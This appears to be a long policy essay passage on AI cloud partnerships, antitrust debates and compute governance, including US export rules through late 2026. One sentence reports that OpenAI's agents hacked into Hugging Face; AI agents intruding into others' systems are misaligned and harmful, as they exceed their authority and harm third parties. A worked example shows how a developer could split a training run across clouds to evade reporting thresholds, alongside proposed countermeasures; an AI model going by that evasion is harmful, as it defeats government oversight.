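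Firms also switch less than they could. The share that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were experimenting. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, an account of a workshop where Fradkin presented related work, adds that a new model rarely takes its customers from other developers. When Anthropic releases a new Claude, for example, few of the new model's users come from Gemini. Perhaps customers stay because the models suit different jobs, or perhaps switching is more trouble than Google's announcement suggests.

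OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, so its users probably switch more often than the average cloud customer. Three of the study's four authors also worked for Amazon or Microsoft, though they state that the views are not their employers'.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures concentration in model inference with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal companies to five. The later figure is still above 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated.

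Du also found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed no steady fall for the most capable. This is consistent with the thousandfold fall that Demirer and colleagues report, because they tracked the price of a fixed level of performance, not the price of the best model available. A customer who needs only 2023 quality now pays very little. Neither study tests whether cloud investment caused these changes.

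### Pressure on the clouds' own models

A cloud provider keeps only a fee when it sells a rival's model, so it has a reason to keep improving its own, particularly when customers can compare the two in one catalogue. ITIF's *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Amazon-Anthropic Partnership* (2024) made this argument about Amazon. The think tank pointed out that Amazon kept selling its own Titan models after investing in Anthropic and was reportedly building a much larger model.

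Microsoft's history is less encouraging. Fortune (2025) reported that the FTC was concerned the company had cancelled some of its own AI work after deciding to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI independently only in October 2025, which suggests that the earlier contract had held it back. An investor with exclusive rights to an excellent model may see little point in paying for a second one.

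The CCIA in effect allows for this in its submission. It says that exclusive deals often matter much more for market structure, "for better or for worse", and it defends Amazon's deal with Anthropic partly on the ground that it was not exclusive. By that standard, the case for Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was weak until April 2026 and has been stronger since.

### Bargaining among backers

The CCIA also argued that companies like Amazon, which can invest in a developer, supply it and sell its models, give developers more possible partners, so a developer that dislikes one offer can look for another. Anthropic told the CMA that Amazon had no seat on its board and no right to observe meetings, and that its investors did not limit its "freedom to partner with others". Anthropic has since also signed with Microsoft, and now has large purchase commitments with all three major clouds.

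OpenAI offers the clearest example. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API two months after OpenAI's deal with Amazon. The timing suggests that a second rich partner gave OpenAI more bargaining power. But few developers have a product that two of the world's largest companies both want so badly, and smaller ones may not gain the same power. Even Anthropic warns investors that cloud providers can see its pricing and could favour their own models.

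### The argument for waiting

Some who doubt that the deals are wholly good still want regulators to hold back. The CCIA argued that if a regulator blocks or delays a useful investment, the developer may fall behind in a fast-moving field and never recover, even if the regulator eventually approves it. Other investors may also stay away. By contrast, if a regulator allows a harmful deal, the CCIA expects high prices or poor quality to attract new competitors. If one company still becomes dominant, the UK has newer powers to regulate its conduct. This reasoning depends on new competitors being able to get enough compute.

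In January 2025, Andrew Ferguson, a Republican FTC commissioner who became chairman later that month, made a more cautious argument. The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish their report on the partnerships, according to the FTC. Ferguson explained his vote in the two-page *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak joined. He accepted the factual part of the report because it drew on company documents and showed the public how the three partnerships worked. He also thought its description of the layers of the AI industry would be useful.

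He rejected Section 5, in which staff set out how the partnerships might affect competition. He thought the study, which had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships among five companies, was too limited to support broad conclusions about the industry "or even about the partnerships themselves". Staff had written that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope, so he thought the Commission should not have published speculation about them. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

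Ferguson thought that AI might be the greatest challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant, and that hasty regulation could stifle it or drive it abroad. But he also wanted the FTC to make sure that those companies did not control AI developers to weaken that challenge. Under his chairmanship the agency continued a broad investigation of Microsoft, and about a third of the questions in one demand for information concerned the company's AI business, according to Fortune.

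Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also objected to Section 5 and wanted the FTC to act "circumspectly" so that the United States would keep its lead in AI. But she wrote that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She also suggested examining whether contracts between cloud companies and developers contain terms or design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products.

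Neither commissioner said that the partnerships increase competition. If three partnerships studied for less than a year are too little evidence to show harm, they can't show a benefit either.

### Competition above, concentration below

Models can compete fiercely while all running on compute from the same few suppliers. AWS earns a fee whether its customer picks GPT or Claude, and it rents compute to both developers. Competition between the two models may lower what the customer pays without lowering what AWS charges either developer. Demirer and colleagues also list computing resources among the limits on competition between makers of closed models.

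When the CMA provisionally found the cloud market highly concentrated, AWS (2025) responded by pointing to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, whose valuation had risen from $2 billion to $19 billion in 18 months, and to the many companies designing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Developers could buy from several providers at once, and several developers did. AWS also noted that about 70% of the world's computing work still ran on companies' own premises, and that small models such as some versions of DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

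The last two points don't help a customer who wants a frontier model from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the weights of those models are secret. Some of the chip designers on AWS's list are the major clouds themselves. The neoclouds have grown, but they have barely reduced the three leaders' combined market share.

AWS's claim that the large clouds compete with one another is better supported. Google has been taking market share from both AWS and Azure. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’* reported that Microsoft made a similar point after the CMA's final report, saying that the industry had "never been so dynamic and competitive" and complaining that the recommendations left out fast-growing Google. Three strong rivals can give a developer real alternatives even if newcomers take little business from them.

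AWS also wanted the CMA to treat cloud services as it had treated AI development, where the regulator thought intervention was not justified because the market was changing so quickly. That argument is harder to accept for cloud services, a business AWS says it started in 2006, because the CMA had nearly two decades of evidence about them and only a few years about the frontier model market.

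## The case that these ties entrench the largest firms

Many critics of the partnerships accept that AI models compete with one another. They worry about the companies that rent out the compute, because these also own shares in the developers, sell the developers' models and make their own. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, set out the argument in an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (2026), *Lina Khan on AI and More*. She described AI as layers: chips, cloud services, models and the applications built on them. Some layers easily come under the control of a few firms, while others could support many competitors.

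Khan accepts that it can make sense for one company to work in several layers of the supply chain. She objects when a company that controls a bottleneck also competes in a layer that could otherwise stay open, because it can then "export" its control along the chain. One remedy she mentions is a rule requiring that company to give everyone access to the bottleneck on equal terms.

In April 2025 the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to Google and Anthropic, and to Microsoft and OpenAI, warning that unchecked partnerships could end up "driving up prices and choking off innovation" (Warren's office, *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers*, 2025). In a 2026 letter, Warren, Wyden and Senator Richard Blumenthal made a similar complaint about deals in which a large company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying it, and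 so avoids a merger review. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply so far, so the warning about prices is a prediction about a market with fewer rivals.

### Denying or rationing compute

Foreclosure means shutting a rival out by denying it an input or a route to customers. For a developer, the obvious input is compute. A developer that gets more compute can train a better model, win more customers and use the revenue to rent even more compute. A supplier that competes with the developer could interrupt this cycle by refusing to rent to it, delivering late, offering older chips or charging more.

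Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC's study, applied this reasoning to Nvidia in 2026. The company has invested in OpenAI and xAI, so when it can't fill every order, it has a reason to serve them before their competitors. Jing says no public evidence suggests that it has done so. She also argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require such favouritism, but that holds only if favouritism is profitable.

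Start-ups can also struggle to get chips even when no one intends to exclude them. In an internal document quoted by FTC staff, an employee of one cloud provider complained that scarce chips were going disproportionately to "a few large customers who are getting steep discounts", and that this encouraged hoarding. The employee called it a problem, so the document is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, but small developers can be left waiting for chips either way.

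### When refusing a rival pays

Economists test a claim of foreclosure by asking whether the supplier could hurt its rival and calculating whether it would profit from doing so.

Suppose a rival developer wants to rent a block of compute from a cloud provider, which would earn a $30 margin on it (all figures here are invented). If the provider refuses, the rival loses $100 of sales. Customers move $40 of that spending to a developer in which the provider owns 9%, and $20 to the provider's own model. The other $40 goes to unrelated developers or isn't spent.

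The partly owned developer has a 50% profit margin, so it makes $20 on its new sales, of which the provider's 9% share is $1.80. The provider also makes $12 from its own model, which has a 60% margin. By refusing, the provider therefore gains $13.80 and loses $30.

The result changes if compute is scarce. The provider can then sell the same block to another customer at the same margin, so it loses nothing by turning the rival away.

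| Effect of refusal on the provider (invented figures) | Compute is plentiful | Compute is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Margin lost on the block | −$30.00 | $0 |
| Gain through the 9% stake | +$1.80 | +$1.80 |
| Gain through its own model | +$12.00 | +$12.00 |
| Total | −$16.20 | +$13.80 |

Scarcity and the provider's own model matter much more to whether refusal is profitable than the small stake does. With plentiful compute, the provider would need to own 90% of the other developer to break even on a refusal. A 27% stake, the size of Microsoft's in OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganisation, would bring in $5.40 instead of $1.80, which is still far too little. But refusal becomes profitable once the provider can recover a little over half of the lost margin from other customers.

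*Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) calls on regulators to make the companies unwind their shareholdings in one another. In the example, selling the stake would remove only $1.80 of the gain from refusal. Khan's concern about companies that control a bottleneck and also compete in the next layer applies to the remaining $12 of that gain.

Some of what the example omits would make refusal less attractive. If the provider rents the block to another independent developer instead, that developer may win some of the $60 that would otherwise go to the provider's own model and its partner. By refusing, the provider would also lose channel fees if it sells the rival's model, as all three major clouds now do with both GPT and Claude.

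The rival can also offer more money. If the lost sales would have earned it $50 of profit, it would rather pay an extra $14 for the block than go without, and the provider would do slightly better by accepting. So even if the critics are right, the harm may come more from high prices and long waits than from outright refusals.

Compute seems scarce at present. The head of AWS said in April 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. According to FTC staff, one provider reasoned internally that building capacity for its AI partner carried little risk, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if the partner ran out of money. That reasoning concerned a partner that couldn't pay, but the same options would also reduce the cost of turning a rival away.

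### What might stop a provider

A provider that refuses to supply one developer may frighten other developers and ordinary cloud customers. Developers sign contracts that last for years, and many ordinary customers also compete with Amazon, Microsoft or Google in some business. In the example, losing other customers worth $14 of margin would wipe out the provider's gain from refusing. The risk of losing customers deters open refusals more than delays, because a provider can easily blame a late delivery on a shortage when there is one.

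Contracts protect the developers that have them. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and can't simply give it to someone else. But a contract covers only the agreed capacity, and a start-up may not have one.

US law offers little help to a developer without a contract. Jing explains that the Supreme Court narrowed the duty to deal with competitors in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A plaintiff must now show that a monopolist gave up profitable business and that only a wish to harm competitors can explain it. A provider that sells the block of compute to another customer at the same margin has given up no profit. Refusal is therefore hardest to challenge in court when it is most likely to be profitable.

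Other suppliers are probably the rival's best protection. If it can rent the same block from Oracle, it keeps its $100 of sales and the provider gains nothing by refusing. Even a direct competitor may be willing to supply it. Jing describes a $45 billion compute deal between Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Google rents compute to OpenAI while selling Gemini in competition with it. These deals suggest that a supplier can earn more by renting to a large developer than it might by taking that developer's sales.

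However, the smaller suppliers are less independent than they look. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says that CoreWeave depended almost entirely on business from companies it was trying to compete with, such as Microsoft. New kinds of AI chip could also give developers more choice, if developers can get enough of them.

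### Raising the cost of leaving

A developer also has to be able to afford to switch suppliers. Suppose it has promised one provider $100 for compute this year, whether or not it uses the compute, and a second provider offers the same compute for $70. The developer would pay $170 in total if it switched, so it stays with the first provider.

A purchase commitment has this effect only up to the promised amount. A fast-growing developer can place additional work elsewhere, as OpenAI did. But the commitments have grown too. In January 2025, FTC staff listed sums in the low billions, and by the end of that year OpenAI had promised Azure another $250 billion.

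Switching providers also takes engineering work. Developers write and tune their software for a particular type of chip, and FTC staff warned that moving it to another provider's chips and services could take a long time. A developer has to pay its engineers during the move and may have to run both systems until the new one works reliably.

Jing is more worried about the smaller cloud providers. She argues that Microsoft and Amazon in effect tied their investments to purchases of their own cloud services. CoreWeave might rent out equally good machines for less, but it can't also invest billions of dollars in the customer. Companies that build applications on GPT or Claude may then choose the cloud where the model runs, so the smaller providers lose still more business. Selling both models on all three major clouds has weakened this effect among those three but helps CoreWeave much less. According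 to Jing, OpenAI itself once threatened antitrust action over cloud spending requirements that it considered too restrictive.

An internal Microsoft email supports the view that the investments were partly meant to keep a customer. Sharma quotes the email, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough but wrote that "my worst case scenario is having them ditch Azure for AWS". Sharma sees this as an attempt to protect Microsoft's cloud business. The email is also evidence that Microsoft regarded AWS as a serious competitor for OpenAI's work, which fits the defenders' claim that the large clouds compete.

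Businesses that buy the models also face obstacles if they want to leave a cloud. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) summarises those the CMA identified: fees for taking data out, interfaces that differ between providers, and staff who have trained on only one system. AWS and Microsoft promised in March 2026 to reduce or remove the fees and make it easier to connect their clouds, and EU law will end switching fees from 2027. The technical differences may well be the larger problem. OVHcloud, a smaller European provider that would like to win these customers, told the CMA that these differences were the most important obstacle.

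### Learning a competitor's plans

A cloud provider has to know how many chips a developer will need, and when, to have them ready. According to FTC staff, one provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". The provider can use that knowledge to choose data centre sites and design chips before other providers know what developers will want.

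The provider can also learn about the developer's business. According to FTC staff, at least one provider saw customer counts for its partner's own API, along with weekly revenue trends. If those figures showed that law firms had doubled their use of a model in two months, the provider could start building its own legal product before competitors noticed the demand.

Some of what partners share is technical. At least one partnership allowed engineers to work inside the other company, and one of the companies called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. At least one provider planned to use the output of its partner's models to train its own. Another provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive.

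These documents date from before September 2024, and FTC staff said that providers could use such information against a partner but had not established that any did. The developers also benefited from some of the exchange, since they received technical support and could influence the design of the providers' chips. That makes it hard to accept the stronger version of the argument in Cecilia Rikap's book *The Rulers*. As Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) summarises it, Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate networks of smaller organisations without owning them, and knowledge flows only to the cloud companies. But a provider that serves many developers can compare them, while each developer sees mainly its own business.

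### Earning from whichever model wins

Another argument is that the large providers profit from AI use whichever developer has the best model, even if they harm nobody. AI Now Institute sums this up as "the house always wins". If compute is scarce, the providers profit because they control much of the supply. If models become more efficient, the providers can serve more customers at lower cost.

Amazon loses little when a Bedrock customer switches from Claude to GPT, because it owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI and has cloud deals of similar size with both. Its cloud deal with Anthropic is worth more than $100 billion over a decade. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, notes that Amazon also agreed to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic. Sharma says that such arrangements create only "the appearance of competition".

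In an interview with Krugman, Khan questioned whether cloud companies want efficient models when they make so much money from inefficient ones, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what an outsider could do with less compute. AI Now, however, expects greater efficiency to increase total demand, which would leave the cloud companies no worse off. Experience so far fits AI Now's prediction better, because spending on cloud infrastructure has kept growing fast even as AI performance has become much cheaper.

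If AI Now is right, though, the foreclosure argument is weaker, because the more a provider earns from every developer, the more it loses by shutting one out. A provider with no favourite model would want all of them to grow. Its power would then lie in what it can charge for compute, and regulators could learn little about that from a wide choice of models. They would need to know whether developers pay more than they would with more suppliers, which is hard for outsiders to check because the negotiated prices are confidential.

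Shared ownership may also make companies less willing to confront each other. OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI start-up Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September Nvidia, an investor in OpenAI, agreed to buy Hugging Face. Khan said that Hugging Face was now unlikely to sue because Nvidia wants OpenAI to continue at full speed, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*. Khan was making a prediction, and start-ups often have other reasons not to sue a much larger company.

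Andrew Ferguson, Khan's successor as FTC chairman, had dismissed the staff's concerns about the partnerships as speculation, but he now shares part of her worry. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" but feared that monopolies in the inputs they need could squeeze them. He named chips, energy and construction as inputs, but not cloud services.

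## The case that concentrated compute helps governments oversee AI

Some people who want governments to supervise AI see an advantage in the concentration of compute that worries competition critics. A regulator can more easily find out who is training a frontier model if only a few companies own enough chips to train one. Researchers call this approach compute governance, which means using control over chips and data centres to observe or restrict how people develop and use AI.

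Three papers, published between October 2023 and March 2024, set out much of the theory. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, co-wrote all of them. US policy has changed a lot since, and the leading developers now rent compute from more suppliers, but the latest rules still include several of the papers' ideas.

### Why governments might start with compute

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to make a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is physical. Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a dataset, a training method or a set of model weights.

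A large training run is also hard to hide, since it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. The data centre's owner can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can deny access. Few companies make advanced chips, so a government can oversee most of the supply through them.

A government could use this position to track who is building powerful AI, steer computing power toward research it wants to encourage, or enforce rules against reckless development. The paper doesn't recommend particular policies. Its 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which would be desirable.

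*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains why rented compute is easier to control than exported chips. A government can't take a chip back once it has left the country, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider knows how much compute its customers are using and can cut off their access at any time.

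### What a cloud provider could do for a government

Egan and Heim based their proposal on know-your-customer rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and report it. They proposed similar duties for cloud providers, but only for customers using about as much compute as the largest models of 2023 had needed. The provider would check a customer's registration, directors and owners, and ask what the compute was for. It would report any customer that showed warning signs from a government list, such as unclear funding.

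*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) went further, proposing that cloud providers help enforce the rules. If a developer asked for 60,000 chips to train a new model, and the law required it to notify the government of a run that large, the provider could demand proof of notification before granting access. During the run, the provider would compare the developer's use with what it had declared. If the developer had declared several small models but seemed to be training one very large one, the provider would alert the regulator and could slow or stop the work.

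Much of this oversight needs no access to the customer's data. The provider already records the type and number of chips and the hours of use for billing, which gives an upper limit on the calculations the customer could have done. Power use and network traffic help show what kind of work it was. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the outside world. A chatbot, by contrast, exchanges messages with its users all day.

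Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one cited experiment, it distinguished between jobs that used ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. But the test jobs were probably more uniform than real ones, and a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent company to the government. The patterns also change. When developers train a model by rewarding it for completed tasks, the chips spend much of their time on inference, so the work probably looks less like the training runs of 2024.

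| What a regulator might ask | Evidence available to the provider | How reliable the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Company records, payment details, internet addresses | Usually good, but a determined customer can fake much of it |
| How much compute did it use? | Chip type, number of chips, hours | Good, because customers can hardly alter billing records |
| Was it training or inference? | Power use, network traffic, chip activity | Probably good for very large jobs; disguising them wastes compute |
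| What data went into the model, and did it pass a safety test? | The customer's code and data | None, unless the provider reads them |

Some newer chips might help with the last row because they have a sealed area that can run a program and confirm what it ran without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use it to prove that a model had taken a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues said that nobody had yet fully validated this in commercial use.

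### A training run split among three clouds

A provider can count only the compute it supplies. Suppose developers must report any training run above 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros), the level the US government chose in 2023. A developer uses 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the developer gets 34% of that in practice. The run therefore uses about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold, although Heim and colleagues use the same figures to illustrate what reaching it would take.

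Now suppose the developer divides the run equally among three providers to avoid reporting it. Each supplies about 0.53 × 10²⁶ operations, or 53% of the threshold, so none of them sees a run that has to be reported. Egan and Heim suggested early warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. Each provider would get the first warning but not the second. With four providers, each would supply 40% and get no warning.

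The developer could split the work in two ways that leave different traces. In a relay, each provider supplies all 60,000 chips for 30 days, and the developer then moves the half-trained model to the next provider. A provider that looked only at total compute would miss this. But 60,000 chips working at that rate would cross the threshold in 57 days, so a rule that also counted capacity would catch it. Heim and colleagues recommended measuring both total compute and capacity for this reason.

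If the three providers instead supply chips at the same time, each supplies only 20,000, which on their own would need about 170 days to reach the threshold, so the work looks less suspicious. However, the chips in a training run have to share their adjustments to the model, so a lot of data would pass between the three sites, and providers meter data that enters or leaves. A provider could tell from this traffic that something outside was involved, but not necessarily what.

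Heim and colleagues thought that splitting would become impractical as models grew. If the threshold is just above the compute used for today's best models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would need more than ten large suppliers. Three suppliers are enough in the example only because the training run uses less than three times the threshold. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a regulator updating the threshold, and there are more large suppliers now that companies such as SpaceX rent out compute.

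Developers also spread their work across cloud providers for ordinary commercial reasons. When OpenAI rented only from Microsoft, Microsoft could count nearly all of OpenAI's compute. Selling models and renting compute through several clouds may be good for competition, but each of OpenAI's providers now sees only its own part of the total.

Providers could compare customer lists to restore that view. Competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, although US authorities have said that companies can share information about cyber threats. Egan and Heim wanted similar guidance for compute, and suggested a cryptographic method that identifies the customers two companies share without revealing the rest. Governments could also punish deliberate splitting, as US law punishes bank customers who break up cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold.

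More simply, every provider could report its large customers to one government office, which would add up the figures. The providers would then not have to share information with each other. The office would still need to recognise when one customer was using several company names.

### US rules from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to putting the theory into practice. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and companies to report very large computing clusters. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. The proposal did not cover American customers. Critics said that checking every foreign customer would harm privacy and US competitiveness.

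President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department seems never to have finalised the customer rule, although in 2021 Trump had ordered identity checks on cloud customers to combat hacking.

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which used export controls, or restrictions on selling sensitive goods abroad, to regulate AI. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, on terms that varied by destination, and would have restricted exports of the weights of closed models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days earlier, BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind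 Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips were renting them. A rule from October 2023 barred exports of the chips to other countries if they were for a company headquartered in China, but it left unclear whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Shanghai start-up INF Tech got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, says the Indonesian operator bought them only after finding its Chinese customer.

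The House of Representatives voted 369–22 on 12 January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of chips as well as their export (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The next day, BIS relaxed another control by agreeing to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). These sales have their own know-your-customer conditions, which require the Chinese importer to vet its customers and keep blacklisted organisations from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

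BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period ended. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or about 20 other places. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

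The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the pace in the earlier example, 750 H100s would take more than 12 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. They also wanted to deny compute only to organisations on a US trade blacklist, because they thought a general ban would push China to develop its own technology faster.

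The new limit applies to capacity, so a customer can't avoid it by moving a job from one provider to the next. It also covers the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network. But a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators and use them for separate jobs, and none of the operators would know about the other rentals.

Chip suppliers have to enforce much of this. They must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says a refusal to provide this information is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before shipping. Nvidia has gone beyond the rule by refusing to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. One dominant supplier can change the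 behaviour of data centres in many countries, as the theory predicts, though here Nvidia, a private company, chose the limit.

The rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and it will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties want stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, after a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese espionage.

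These controls show that a government can require companies to count compute and identify who is using it. They are much weaker evidence about oversight of frontier AI in general, because they depend on where a customer has its headquarters rather than on how dangerous its model might be. An American company can train the most powerful model in the world in an American data centre without triggering the November rule.

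### Objections to relying on compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Egan and Heim proposed reviewing the threshold regularly. They also argued that the most powerful new models would still need the most compute, so a government would hear about them first. That gives the government some warning of a new danger, but doesn't stop others from reproducing the model later with less compute. Some small, specialised models that could help design chemical weapons never needed much compute.

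Open-weight models are harder to oversee. Once a developer has published the weights, no cloud provider can withdraw them, and a few chips may be enough to run a copy. A government could still act earlier, while the model is being trained. The US government has alleged that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit. If so, control over rented compute could have affected at least one important developer of open models, but only before it released them.

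China could also escape US oversight by making its own chips. Telepolis reported in January 2026 that even the best chips from Huawei and Cambricon were slower than Western ones and used more power. Chinese companies' efforts to rent Nvidia chips abroad also suggest that domestic chips are worse. The Western lead may not last, though, and each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

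Heim and colleagues responded to privacy concerns by arguing that only a few large companies would face checks and that billing data would be enough to answer most questions. The November rule is more intrusive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the compute. Foreign companies may not want to give an American supplier that information, particularly when US authorities can demand it. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.

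One objection is that overseeing AI through a few firms could protect those firms from competition. Small providers have fewer lawyers and engineers to handle the checks, and a government that relies on three companies for information may be reluctant to see them lose business. Heim and colleagues expected little effect on competition because the duties would apply only to jobs costing tens of millions of dollars or more, but they conceded that new requirements could still add to the power of the largest clouds. Microsoft, which runs one of those clouds, had called for know-your-customer checks.

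The November rule gives the objection some support. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but generally exempts recipients headquartered in the US if the supplier reports the shipments. A Malaysian cloud company therefore faces a delay in equipping a data centre that AWS can avoid, even if both are building in the same city. The rule is meant to prevent smuggling, but the exemption still helps the American clouds.

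Providers may also be poor supervisors of companies they partly own. A report that halted a Claude training run, for example, could reduce the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues wrote that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Google trains Gemini on its own machines, so no outside supplier could check that work.

Heim and colleagues suggested inspections, a whistleblower scheme and, if necessary, using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. Egan and Heim had proposed paying whistleblowers. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would not cover false reports about a training run inside the United States.

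Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Cloud providers would probably need similar pressure, especially where an honest report would cost them money. Compute governance would work best with a few large providers that had no financial interest in the developers they monitored, but all three major clouds have such an interest.

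## The case that concentrated compute makes other countries dependent

The US government can use compute to oversee AI because Nvidia and the three major clouds are American. Most other governments are only customers of these companies. Many of these governments fear being overcharged, having US policy limit what they can buy, or losing access altogether.

The European Commission made the fullest official statement of this fear alongside its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill from 3 June. The Commission says European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-EU companies control over 70%. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, warned of "kill switches", according to The Straits Times' *EU targets Big Tech dependence with ‘made-in-Europe’ drive*. She wanted to be "always able to control the services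 and control the data in Europe" in critical fields. Pala (2026) reported that she called cloud services "a prerequisite for AI" later that month, when the Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should face its gatekeeper rules.

Nine days after the Commission published the bill, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide. Nolan (2026) collected the reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI was as essential as electricity and that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called AI capability "the central question for our national security and defense". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with middle powers such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

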